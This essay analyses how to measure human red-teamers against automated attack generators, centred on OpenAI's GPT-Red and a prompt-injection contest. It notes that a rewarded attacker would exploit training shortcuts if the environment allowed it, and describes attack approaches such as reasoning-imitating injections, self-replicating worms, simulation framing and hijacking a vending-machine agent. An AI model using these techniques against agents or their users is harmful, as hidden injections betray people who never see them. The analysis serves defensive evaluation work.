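# Measuring the value of human red-teamers against automated attack generation

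## Red-teaming and what one attacker's value can mean

Red-teaming an AI system means deliberately attacking it so that its developer can fix the faults before someone else exploits them. Microsoft traces the name to the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran exercises in which red teams played the Soviet Union and blue teams played the United States and its allies. Computer security specialists borrowed the term a few decades later, and Microsoft formed a red team for AI in 2018. A red-teamer is a person who does this work. An automated attacker is a program, usually a language model, that does the same work, and the target is the model or system under attack. Developers now use both kinds of attacker, and whether to pay for one more person depends partly on what that person would add to the people and programs already at work.

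### From the brief to the fix

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs a red-teaming campaign with outsiders. Staff first write down what they do not yet know about the model and draw up a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what resources and to what end. They then choose testers to match. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and signs of power-seeking, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it gave more weight to misinformation and bias. Staff also choose which version of the model to give the testers. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but the findings may be obsolete by release, while testing the finished product shows what users will face, but only once they already have it.

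The red-teamer then sends an attack to the target, reads the response, changes something and tries again. Each attack sent counts as one attempt. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model, decides whether the attempt succeeded. OpenAI asks its red-teamers to record the exchange, the type of harm, a risk level and their reasons for choosing that level. Staff then work out whether the behavior breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one, and they turn good attacks into automated tests that they can rerun on later models. For instance, red-teamers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked, and OpenAI used their recordings to build a safeguard and a test for the fault. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams develop the mitigations, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel,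 Minnich and colleagues, 2025).

Most of the studies cover two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that overrides what the developer or user asked for. Attackers often hide it in material, such as an email, web page or code file, that the model reads while working for someone else. The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas the victim of a hidden injection is usually the user, who may never find out. In one test from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker tried to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

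### Who does the attacking

Some red-teamers are employees. Microsoft's team had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024, and Bullwinkel and colleagues stress that its people attack whole products, including the databases and filters around the model. For knowledge their employees lack, developers also contract outside experts such as doctors, chemists and speakers of less common languages. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, a Microsoft announcement from July 2026, calls outside expertise essential in many cases. The company has funded 18 university labs on six continents and is assembling a network of specialists by language, region and field.

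Crowdworkers are cheaper and far less specialized. The best-documented case is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), in which 324 Americans talked to an AI assistant, tried to get it to say harmful things, and produced 38,961 attacks. Most of the participants came through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations.

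Contests are open to anyone. The security company Gray Swan runs the best known of them, and Dziemian and colleagues report on one with 464 participants and a $40,000 prize pool. Participants worked on scenarios, each a fixed combination of setting and harmful goal, and had to make the target carry out the harmful action without hinting at it in its final reply to the user. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the prizes in the company's latest contest had reached $300,000 by October 2026. Gray Swan's community has about 15,000 members, and the top performer on its original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work, because attacking agents takes more technical preparation than fooling a chatbot did.

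Bounties pay only, or almost only, for a specified result. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a model behind a prototype safeguard, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one over two months. An attack counted only if it drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. OpenAI (2026) has a similar program for biological risks, in which participants must apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. In July 2026 it doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, and it may pay smaller sums for partial wins.

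An automated attacker sends an attack, observes the response and revises, much as a person does. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model of the same name, which OpenAI trained against defending models. OpenAI then compared it with human red-teamers on a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI says it will continue human red-teaming alongside GPT-Red.

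### Why the success rate does not measure value

Studies of attacks usually report the attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by a denominator. Comparing attackers by this rate requires choosing the same denominator for each. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) states that the field has no standard definition of success, and the contest data show how much the rate can vary with what is counted. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for a verdict and succeeded with 8,648, a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust target, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

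The gap between the last two figures is mostly arithmetic. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, this comes to 98%. The number 392 is from a published comparison that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes. One jailbreak method scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request in which to find a success and the second had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses more random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests.

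The target model matters as much. Success rates per attempt in the contest ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a red-teamer who spent the two weeks on Gemini could look 17 times as good as an equally able one who spent them on Opus. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, held the attacks constant and found a wider spread. The same 1,849 prompts produced violations 44% of the time from the leading open-weight model and under 1% of the time from the two best closed ones. The goals can also be easy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden political requests in a well-known evaluation and judged that only one would clearly break the policy if answered.

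The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded also introduces error. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65% of the real successes. A classifier built for the job caught 97%, but about one in six of the successes it reported was false. These errors matter more because they are uneven. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets each fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on one target and mostly misses on the other. Uneven errors can also distort comparisons between attackers. In one case in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the best reported success rate had the lowest rate after a correction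 for false positives. Human judgments aren't fully reliable either. When Ganguli and colleagues had several people rate the same attacks, agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to yes or no.

In the contest, the number of successes against each target rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, so a raw total largely rewards persistence. Dividing by attempts corrects for this but penalizes experimentation. A red-teamer who tries forty unusual ideas to find one that works will have a worse success rate than someone who copies an attack that recently worked.

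Copying is probably the most serious problem with valuing people by their success rates. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates only within the same target and scenario, and among the remaining successes they found 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by one person. These worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Ganguli and colleagues saw a cruder version among crowdworkers, some of whom reused a single sentence and changed a word or two, which made sense because they were paid by the task. Repeats show how widely a trick works, but the 63 attacks are still one technique, meaning the same underlying trick in different wordings, and a success rate counts it 63 times.

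### Skill, diversity and marginal contribution

The success rate does not distinguish between skill, diversity and marginal contribution. Skill is an attacker's chance of success, adjusted for the difficulty of the target and the effort spent. Diversity is how little the findings of a group's members overlap. Marginal contribution is what one attacker adds to a group's findings by joining. A very skilled red-teamer adds nothing if the others have already found everything that person finds, while a mediocre one may add a lot by being the only member who reads Tamil.

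What a developer is buying is knowledge of weaknesses, so that is what a measure of value should count. Let W(i) be the set of distinct weaknesses that attacker i finds within a given budget, and let W(S) be the set that a group S finds between them, with each weakness listed once however many people found it. Give each weakness w a severity s(w). The value of the group is then

$$v(S) = \sum_{w \in W(S)} s(w)$$

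and the marginal contribution of attacker i to the group is v(S with i) − v(S). Suppose three attackers make 100 attempts each on a system with three weaknesses: X with severity 3, Y with severity 2 and Z with severity 4.

| Attacker | Successes in 100 attempts | Weaknesses found | Value alone | Added to the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | X | 3 | 0 |
| B | 5 | X, Y | 5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | Z | 4 | 4 |

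The three together are worth 9. Attacker A has by far the best success rate but is the one the developer could do without, while C succeeded once and is the hardest to replace. Working alone, A would have been worth 3, so marginal contribution depends on who else is already there. The Shapley value accounts for this by averaging over every order in which the attackers could have joined. Under this definition, an extra attacker never lowers the total, and the amount they add shrinks or stays the same as the group grows. In real teams, an attacker can add more to a larger group because people give each other ideas. Results also depend on luck, and C might have found nothing on another day, so for planning v(S) has to be an expected value.

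The formula requires judging what makes a weakness distinct and how severe it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish the technique an attacker uses, the weakness in the system that lets it work and the impact that follows, and they note that a single attack may involve several of each. Counting weaknesses is the right choice for a developer who wants to fix the system. A rough test of whether two attacks exploit the same weakness is whether one repair would stop both, though one weakness may need several mitigations. To judge severity, Oathout and colleagues score the user's request and the model's response separately, then combine the two scores. Severity also depends on the setting. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model poses much greater risk when it summarizes patient records than when it helps with creative writing.

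No one can observe v(S) directly, because judges make mistakes, people work on different targets for different lengths of time, and their findings overlap. Crowdsourcing research has long dealt with a similar problem. A company that pays people to label images often knows neither the right labels nor which workers are careful, but if several workers label the same images, it can estimate both from the pattern of agreement. Ganguli and colleagues took a step in this direction when they fitted a statistical model to estimate how effective each crowdworker was, and found that only some were particularly effective. About 50 of their workers had produced roughly 80% of the attacks, the sort of imbalance such methods have to handle. The analogy has an important limit, though, because a labeler who disagrees with everyone else is usually wrong, while a red-teamer who finds something nobody else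 found may be the most valuable person in the group.

There are roughly three views on where human red-teamers now add value. The first is that machines now outperform people at finding attacks, and the main evidence for it is OpenAI's result of 84% against 13%. The second is that a few experts supply most of the value and the rest of the crowd adds little. The third is that a varied group of people finds weaknesses that both the experts and the machines miss.

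## The case that automated attackers now outperform people

Automated attackers often used to repeat known strategies or produce novel but ineffective attacks, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. The best ones now are language models that can work out from a target's response why an attack failed and write a better one. OpenAI has trained one of them, GPT-Red, at a scale it normally reserves for its main products.

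Part of an automated attacker's advantage is that it can keep trying without rest, and small chances of success add up over many attempts. With a fixed 1% chance per attempt, fifty attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success. An attacker that also learns from its failures does better. If its chance per attempt rises steadily from 1% to 5% over the same fifty attempts, the overall chance is about 78%.

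OpenAI tested how much an attacker gains by learning from earlier attempts. It gave one language model a fixed number of queries to a target, either as separate attempts or in a sequence where the model could see its earlier results. The model succeeded more often in sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. In the contest that supplied the human attacks for OpenAI's later comparison, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants as a group did not get noticeably more efficient over the two weeks. This may only be because those who improved moved on to harder scenarios.

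OpenAI also argues that human exercises cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety needed to train robust models. Developers make models robust by training them on attacks, and a model trained on only a small collection learns to resist those attacks but remains vulnerable to others. The whole contest yielded fewer than 9,000 successful attacks, which is a lot for a test but rather few for training on the scale OpenAI has in mind.

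### How GPT-Red works

OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, using reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The training used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI has trained GPT-Red on both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but less on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several messages and attacks that use images.

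Each training round for hidden prompt injection starts with an ordinary job for an AI agent, such as searching the web or fixing code. The training system picks a defending model, a harmful goal (such as sending private data to an outside server) and a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as an email body or a web page. GPT-Red typically sees the user's latest message and the original content of that place. It writes an attack to a file and calls a tool that plants the attack, runs the defender and returns a record of what the defender did. The tool often also returns the probabilities the defender assigned to its words, which can show that a failed attack nearly succeeded.

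GPT-Red can then revise and query again. It can also write code that generates many variants and tests them all at once. When it stops revising or runs out of time, it submits a final attack, which is the only one that counts.

The next step is to check that the attack is valid. A criminal who controls one web page cannot rewrite the victim's search tool, but a model rewarded for success will exploit that sort of shortcut if the training environment allows it. OpenAI enforces the limits with ordinary programs and language models, and an invalid attack scores zero. For jailbreaks, an extra rule prohibits attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the target to translate or reformat it, because the attacker would gain nothing new.

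If the attack is valid, the defender resumes its job with the attack in place. GPT-Red is rewarded when the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the original job, so it gains little by refusing to work. Both models then update, and the cycle repeats. This is self-play, as when a chess program improves by playing against itself. In a smaller trial run, OpenAI saw the attacker's success rate dip whenever the defender learned to block a strategy and recover when the attacker found another. The attacks were crude early in training and became complicated later.

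When trained against one defender, the attacker often settled into a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. In a test with nine of them, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each. Variety also matters for the defense. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more AI-written injections left agents easier to hijack.

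OpenAI also ran a controlled comparison of defenders trained against different attackers. Those trained against a self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust, ahead of those trained against a fixed language model, with or without the query tool. This is good evidence for self-play, but weaker evidence about how automated attackers compare with people, because no group of defenders trained on human attacks.

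Two further tests used GPT-Red outside its training environments. In the first, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each attempted ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, and could take the tasks in any order and apply lessons from one to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. In the second, GPT-Red practiced on a simulation and then attacked a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and accepted messages from customers. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

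### What the 84% and the 13% measure

To compare its models with people on GPT-5.1, OpenAI removed the human-written attacks from its copy of the contest's scenarios and had the models write new ones. These scenarios differ from those in GPT-Red's training. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack, with no access to the target, did about as well as the people. The query tool raised GPT-5.5's success rate considerably, and GPT-Red did best.

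The 84% for GPT-Red and the 13% for people may not measure the same thing. OpenAI's post describes both as shares of scenarios. In the technical paper, OpenAI calls the measure the average attack success rate and does not define the denominator for the human figure. The contest's published data narrow down what that denominator could be.

| Possible meaning of the 13% | What the contest data show | Does it fit? |
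|---|---|---|
| Successes per attempt | At most 8.5% for any target | No |
| Scenarios that people broke at least once | At least 35% for GPT-5.1 | No |
| Successes per submission | 12.8% across all targets | Only if OpenAI pooled the targets or GPT-5.1 was typical |
| Human attacks that work when rerun on GPT-5.1 | 2.5% to 53%, depending on the target | Yes |

The second row matters most because it gives the natural meaning of "13% of scenarios". Dziemian and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest share of broken scenarios of any target, at 35%, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least that share. Their benchmark, built from the contest, includes 109 attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario. Those attacks must come from at least 13 scenarios, and GPT-5.1 faced at most 37, which also gives a share of at least 35%.

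The 13% human success rate most likely comes from rerunning old attacks on GPT-5.1. OpenAI describes taking a dataset of scenarios that contained human attacks and replacing those attacks with new ones, so the obvious human baseline is the success rate of the originals on GPT-5.1. Most of the originals were probably written for other models. Only 4% of the 2,679 attacks in the contest benchmark came from successes against GPT-5.1, although OpenAI may have used a different selection. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the same GPT models they had first succeeded against, at least half worked again, far more than 13%.

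If this reading is right, 13% is the chance that one human attack, usually developed against a different model, also works on GPT-5.1. The 84% is what GPT-Red achieved after practicing on GPT-5.1 itself. People also practiced on GPT-5.1, but the 13% reflects little of that practice. A better measure of their results is the share of GPT-5.1's scenarios that at least one person broke. That share is at least 35% and could be much higher, since people broke every scenario on the weakest models. However, this measure favors people in one respect, because it combines the work of many participants (130 to 160 for most targets), while GPT-Red is one attacker.

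GPT-Red is clearly very good at this task, but the result does not show that it is six times as good as people. The tie between people and the ordinary GPT-5.5 may be the stronger evidence for automated attackers. On the rerun reading, each side was judged by individual attacks that mostly had not been tuned to GPT-5.1. People had feedback from real targets, and their attacks were probably selected for having worked on at least one of them, yet GPT-5.5 matched the human attacks with no feedback.

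Feedback during the attack was broadly similar for people and for GPT-Red. Contest participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew which harmful action they had to cause, saw the target's responses and could try as often as they liked before submitting. GPT-Red could also query the target repeatedly, and it could write code, which let it test variants far faster than a person can type them. OpenAI plots success against the number of queries for GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, and GPT-Red is ahead at equal numbers, but there is no such curve for people. Contest participants also had 13 models to choose from, and GPT-5.1 was added only for the second of the two main waves and received the fewest attempts of any target.

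The human attacks may also have faced a different configuration of GPT-5.1 from the one people had practiced on. The contest ran most models, including GPT-5.1, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. OpenAI ran its robustness tests at a high reasoning setting but does not specify the setting for this comparison. The effect may be small. For Kimi K2, the only model Dziemian and colleagues tested both ways, reasoning lowered the success rate of rerun attacks from 35% to 30%.

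GPT-Red probably didn't train against GPT-5.1. OpenAI says that GPT-Red trained against past models up to GPT-5.5, without listing them all, but elsewhere the paper counts earlier versions through GPT-5.2 as held out, meaning that GPT-Red did not train against them. These held-out models are still closely related to the ones it did train against, and they are easier to attack. GPT-5.1 predates OpenAI's use of trained attackers to harden its models, and GPT-Red's attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

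OpenAI notes in a footnote that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red missed. This caveat is more important than its place in a footnote suggests, because the comparison covers only writing attacks for scenarios that were already defined. Gray Swan and its partners had decided beforehand what could go wrong in each scenario, where the attacker could plant text and what would count as harm.

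People may not be the only ones who find new classes of attack. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a class in which planted text imitates the target's reasoning, and the target acts on it as its own. These attacks worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI acknowledges that outside researchers independently found the same class at about the same time. In late 2025, contest participants used a strategy matching that description in nearly 14,000 attempts, and it had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies Dziemian and colleagues identified. OpenAI does not date its own discovery, so it is hard to say who was first.

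A more recent example comes from *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), which reports that GPT-Red found injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. OpenAI disclosed the finding in September 2026 and said it had seen no effects outside simulations. Stav Cohen and two co-authors had already described worms of this kind in a 2024 paper that Dziemian and colleagues cite. GPT-Red can evidently reach ideas that experts consider important without being given a finished attack, but neither example is a class of attack that people had clearly missed.

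Developers other than OpenAI are also building such systems, and the contest scenarios are becoming a common test for them. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) introduces PIMiner, an automated attacker meant to close the gap between systems that search for attacks and systems that train a model to write them. Its developers tested it on the same contest's scenarios and on an older benchmark, with targets including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

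### Old attacks on a new model

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Attacks that imitate the target's reasoning nearly always worked on GPT-5.1, but they worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. OpenAI also reran the contest's human attacks on GPT-5.6, and none worked. The automated judge recorded one success, but human inspection showed that this was a mistake.

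The people who wrote those attacks never saw GPT-5.6 respond and could not revise them, so the result doesn't show that people can no longer break the model. Attacks also stop working quickly, and many of the contest's attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the model those attacks had originally broken. OpenAI gives overfitting to fixed sets of attacks as a reason for building GPT-Red, and Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt have broken defenses with reported attack success rates of zero.

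The closest thing to a fresh attack in OpenAI's results is GPT-Red's own attempt on GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios, using the query tool. Its success rate was below 4%, but apparently not zero. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it was better prepared for GPT-Red than for any other attacker. A person with different habits might do better or worse. OpenAI reports no exercise in which people attacked GPT-5.6 afresh in these scenarios. Someone could have succeeded, since GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89% on several sets of hard attacks and unfamiliar scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training.

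Other developers still pay for new human attacks, presumably because they expect people to find weaknesses. The Gray Swan contest that opened in October 2026 released new scenarios each week, and Kahn names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as its prize sponsors.

### When people choose to automate

The largest study comparing manual and automated attacks is older and concerns simpler tools. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free site run by the security company Dreadnode. In the site's challenges, users have to make a protected language model do something forbidden, such as reveal a secret. They could type into a chat window or connect a program using sample code from the site. The data cover 30 challenges over 400 days, ending in March 2025.

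Mulla and colleagues counted each user's work on one challenge as a separate case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases when they automated at least part of the work, and in 47.6% when they worked entirely by hand. Automation had the higher success rate on most individual challenges, so the gap does not simply reflect automators picking easier ones. On certain challenges that called for creative reasoning, however, users who succeeded by hand were often about five times as fast as those who succeeded with automation.

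Few users automated their attacks, and those who did chose to. Mulla and colleagues give the share as 5.2%, but describe it as a share of users in one place and of attacks in another. It appears to be a share of user-challenge pairs, because users tried 3.96 challenges each on average, which makes about 6,600 pairs, and 347 of those involved automation. Someone who writes a program to attack a language model is likely to know more about the subject, and to care more about winning, than someone who types a few messages and leaves. Such a person might well have beaten the average by hand. The study cannot separate the benefit of the program from the knowledge and motivation of the person who wrote it.

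The classification method probably widened the gap. Nobody recorded whether a program was running, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it from behavior. They initially labeled sessions with 10 or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, then used a statistical classifier and two language models for the less obvious cases. The number of requests was also the classifier's most important feature. As a result, many people who gave up early went into the manual group almost by definition, while extreme persistence counted as automation. The two language models also disagreed, with one flagging 580 sessions as automated and the other 881.

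More than half of the automated cases were hybrids, in which the same person worked partly by hand and partly with a program. Hybrids succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for fully automated efforts. The hybrids may have had the harder cases, since people often turn to a program after failing to solve a puzzle by hand, so the gap does not necessarily mean that human involvement made things worse. Finding out would require randomly assigning people to work with or without automation. A more basic problem for measuring a red-teamer's value is that every automated attack in Crucible had a person behind it who chose the approach and started the program. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategies and programs carry them out.

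### Attackers who stay the same while targets improve

A different argument concerns how automated attacks are likely to develop. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models to see how jailbreak success depends on their relative capability. The researchers used open models as attackers and removed their safety training, because models that refuse harmful requests tend to refuse red-teaming too. The attackers used four published methods that imitate human tactics such as role-play and gradual persuasion. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, and a single success counted as a jailbreak for that request.

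Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Writing *m* for the score as a fraction, with A for the attacker and T for the target, the capability gap δ and its relation to the success rate are

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(m_A) - \operatorname{logit}(m_T), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = a + b\,\delta,$$

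where logit(*x*) = log(*x*/(1 − *x*)), and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each target. The logit stretches out the ends of the scale, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The result is an S-shaped curve. An attacker well ahead of its target nearly always succeeds, one well behind nearly always fails, and the success rate changes fastest in between.

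The data fitted this fairly well. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Success against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, about 62%, and quickly once it passed that score. Four early Llama models from Meta were much harder to break than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the fitted curve for targets.

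They then applied the trend to people by treating a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. This attacker's capability gap is about +1.7 against a target that scores 62% and about −0.8 against one that scores 95%. Because models become more capable each year and people largely don't, they forecast that human red-teaming will keep losing effectiveness.

The general direction matches what contest organizers have seen. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in September 2024, clever red-teamers could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day, and that developers have made their models substantially more robust since then. But Panfilov and colleagues tested no human attackers, so the forecast for people is extrapolated from models. Exam scores are also an odd proxy for the ability to get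 a model to misbehave. An exam in chemistry or law would probably not have identified the lawyer who topped Gray Swan's original platform. There is a hint of this in Panfilov and colleagues' own results, where scores in subjects such as psychology predicted attacking ability better than scores in science and engineering did.

The contest offers a rough check with real human attackers, although it involved prompt injections and a different exam. Across the contest's 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.31) between a model's score on hard science questions and the success rate of attacks against it, and this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the more capable models and was also the easiest to break. Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted better. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more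 than its raw capability, which also fits the early Llama models that were hard to break. If so, human attackers lose ground mainly because developers work on robustness, and attackers could regain some of it whenever a developer neglects that work.

The assumption of fixed ability is also doubtful, because people can use better tools. A red-teamer in 2026 can have a language model draft attacks and use a short program to send hundreds of variants. OpenAI's results suggest how much this could help, since an ordinary GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's special training, improved a great deal once it could query the target. In the formula, the attacker's score then depends at least partly on the best model the person can get, so it rises as models improve. OpenAI also found GPT-Red easy to steer with a few examples or general advice about strategy, so even the strongest automated attacker can use a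 person's ideas. Measuring how much those ideas add would require comparing a person working with GPT-Red to GPT-Red alone, but OpenAI's 84% and 13% come from the two working separately.

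## The case that a few skilled people supply most of the value

The 13% in OpenAI's comparison is an average over attacks by many people. Those who think a few experts supply most of the value consider that average irrelevant, because a developer needs only one person to find the technique that works almost everywhere before a criminal does. That person's discovery can justify paying for a large group in which nearly everyone else finds nothing.

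Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Its reason is that someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a partial jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each question, independent of the others. The chance of getting detailed help with all the steps of a ten-step process is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, it is close to 100%. A developer that weights weaknesses by severity should therefore give a universal jailbreak far more weight than a partial one, and the person who finds it may contribute more value than the rest of the group combined.

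### Why the best matters more than the average

Let skill follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures the spread. If *n* people take part, the expected skill of the best of them is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma,$$

where *c* depends only on the number of people. It is about 1.5 for 10 people, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. In a group of 100, a tenth more spread raises the expected best by a quarter of a standard deviation. To get the same effect by training, a developer would have to improve every member of the group by that much. Doubling the group to 200 people does about as well.

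So a group with a lower average can be better to hire. Suppose a developer is choosing between an open crowd and a screened group whose average is half a standard deviation higher but whose spread is only 60% as wide. If it hires two people, the best of them is expected to be 0.84 standard deviations above the crowd's average if they come from the screened group, and 0.56 if they come from the crowd. With six hires the two options are about equal, and with 100 the expected best is 2.0 from the screened group and 2.5 from the crowd. Screening for general competence can therefore backfire if it also removes unusual people.

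Group size matters most when the target is hard. If breaking it takes skill 2.5 standard deviations above average, only about 0.6% of people can do it. A group of 100 has a 46% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 400 has a 92% chance.

The formula assumes a bell curve, and if exceptional attackers are more common than that implies, the best person will be further ahead. A bigger problem is that luck alone can produce the same gap. If 100 equally able people attempt the same task and their results vary by chance along a bell curve, the best result will still be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so one spectacular result is weak evidence of skill.

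### Fifty people in the prompt injection contest

The Gray Swan contest that OpenAI later used to test GPT-Red provides some of the best public data on how successful attacks are distributed among participants. Its 464 participants made about 270,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues built 18 scenarios around agents that use tools such as email, 15 around coding agents and 8 around agents that operate a computer screen. They used four of these scenarios in a pilot and excluded them from the main results. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether its reply revealed the attack. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-using agents, 3.1% on computer-use agents and 2.5% on coding agents.

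According to a chart in the appendix, the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% each of attempts, submissions and successes. That works out at an average of roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes per person. The other 414 people averaged about 80 attempts and two or three successes.

Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The influence is clear, but it's unclear whether it came from skill. If the same 50 people top each list, they succeeded in about 3.2% of their attempts, as did everybody else, and had far more successes because they tried far more often. If the lists differ somewhat, the 50 most successful people did better per attempt than average, but the published figures don't show by how much. An equal success rate could also hide real skill, since someone who makes thousands of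 attempts has probably finished the easy scenarios and moved on to the hard ones.

The evidence on wide-ranging attacks gives the expert view more support. Dziemian and colleagues used a computer to compare the wording of successful attacks and found five groups of near-copies that had worked in at least three scenarios.

| General approach | Scenarios | Models | Attacks | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
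| Presents the exchange as a simulation | 21 | 9 | 63 | 1 |
| Imitates a formal document that replaces the usual rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Lays out its demands as high-priority rules | 7 | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Assigns the model an invented ethical setting | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Opens with harmless material and then changes course | 3 | 9 | 19 | 9 |

Four different people each wrote one of the four attack families that worked in the most scenarios. Successes against two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, rose sharply at about the time participants discovered attacks that worked widely. We would expect this pattern if a few discoveries mattered more than the crowd's steady work.

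Calling these families "universal" is an overstatement, though. The largest worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, but its 63 attacks can have succeeded in at most 63 of the 189 possible combinations. Its author may not have tried the rest. The general approach, presenting the exchange as a simulation, was not rare. Participants used it in 9,263 attempts, and 3.7% of these succeeded, barely above the contest average. If this person had an advantage, it was probably in execution, or in the patience to reuse one good version across scenarios.

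A developer might value the few people who can break the strongest models because their attacks often work on other models too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran old attacks, the 44 that had originally broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which helped with the analysis, also highlights this asymmetry in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. If this asymmetry holds generally, a developer learns more from one person who can break Opus than from dozens who can break Qwen3.

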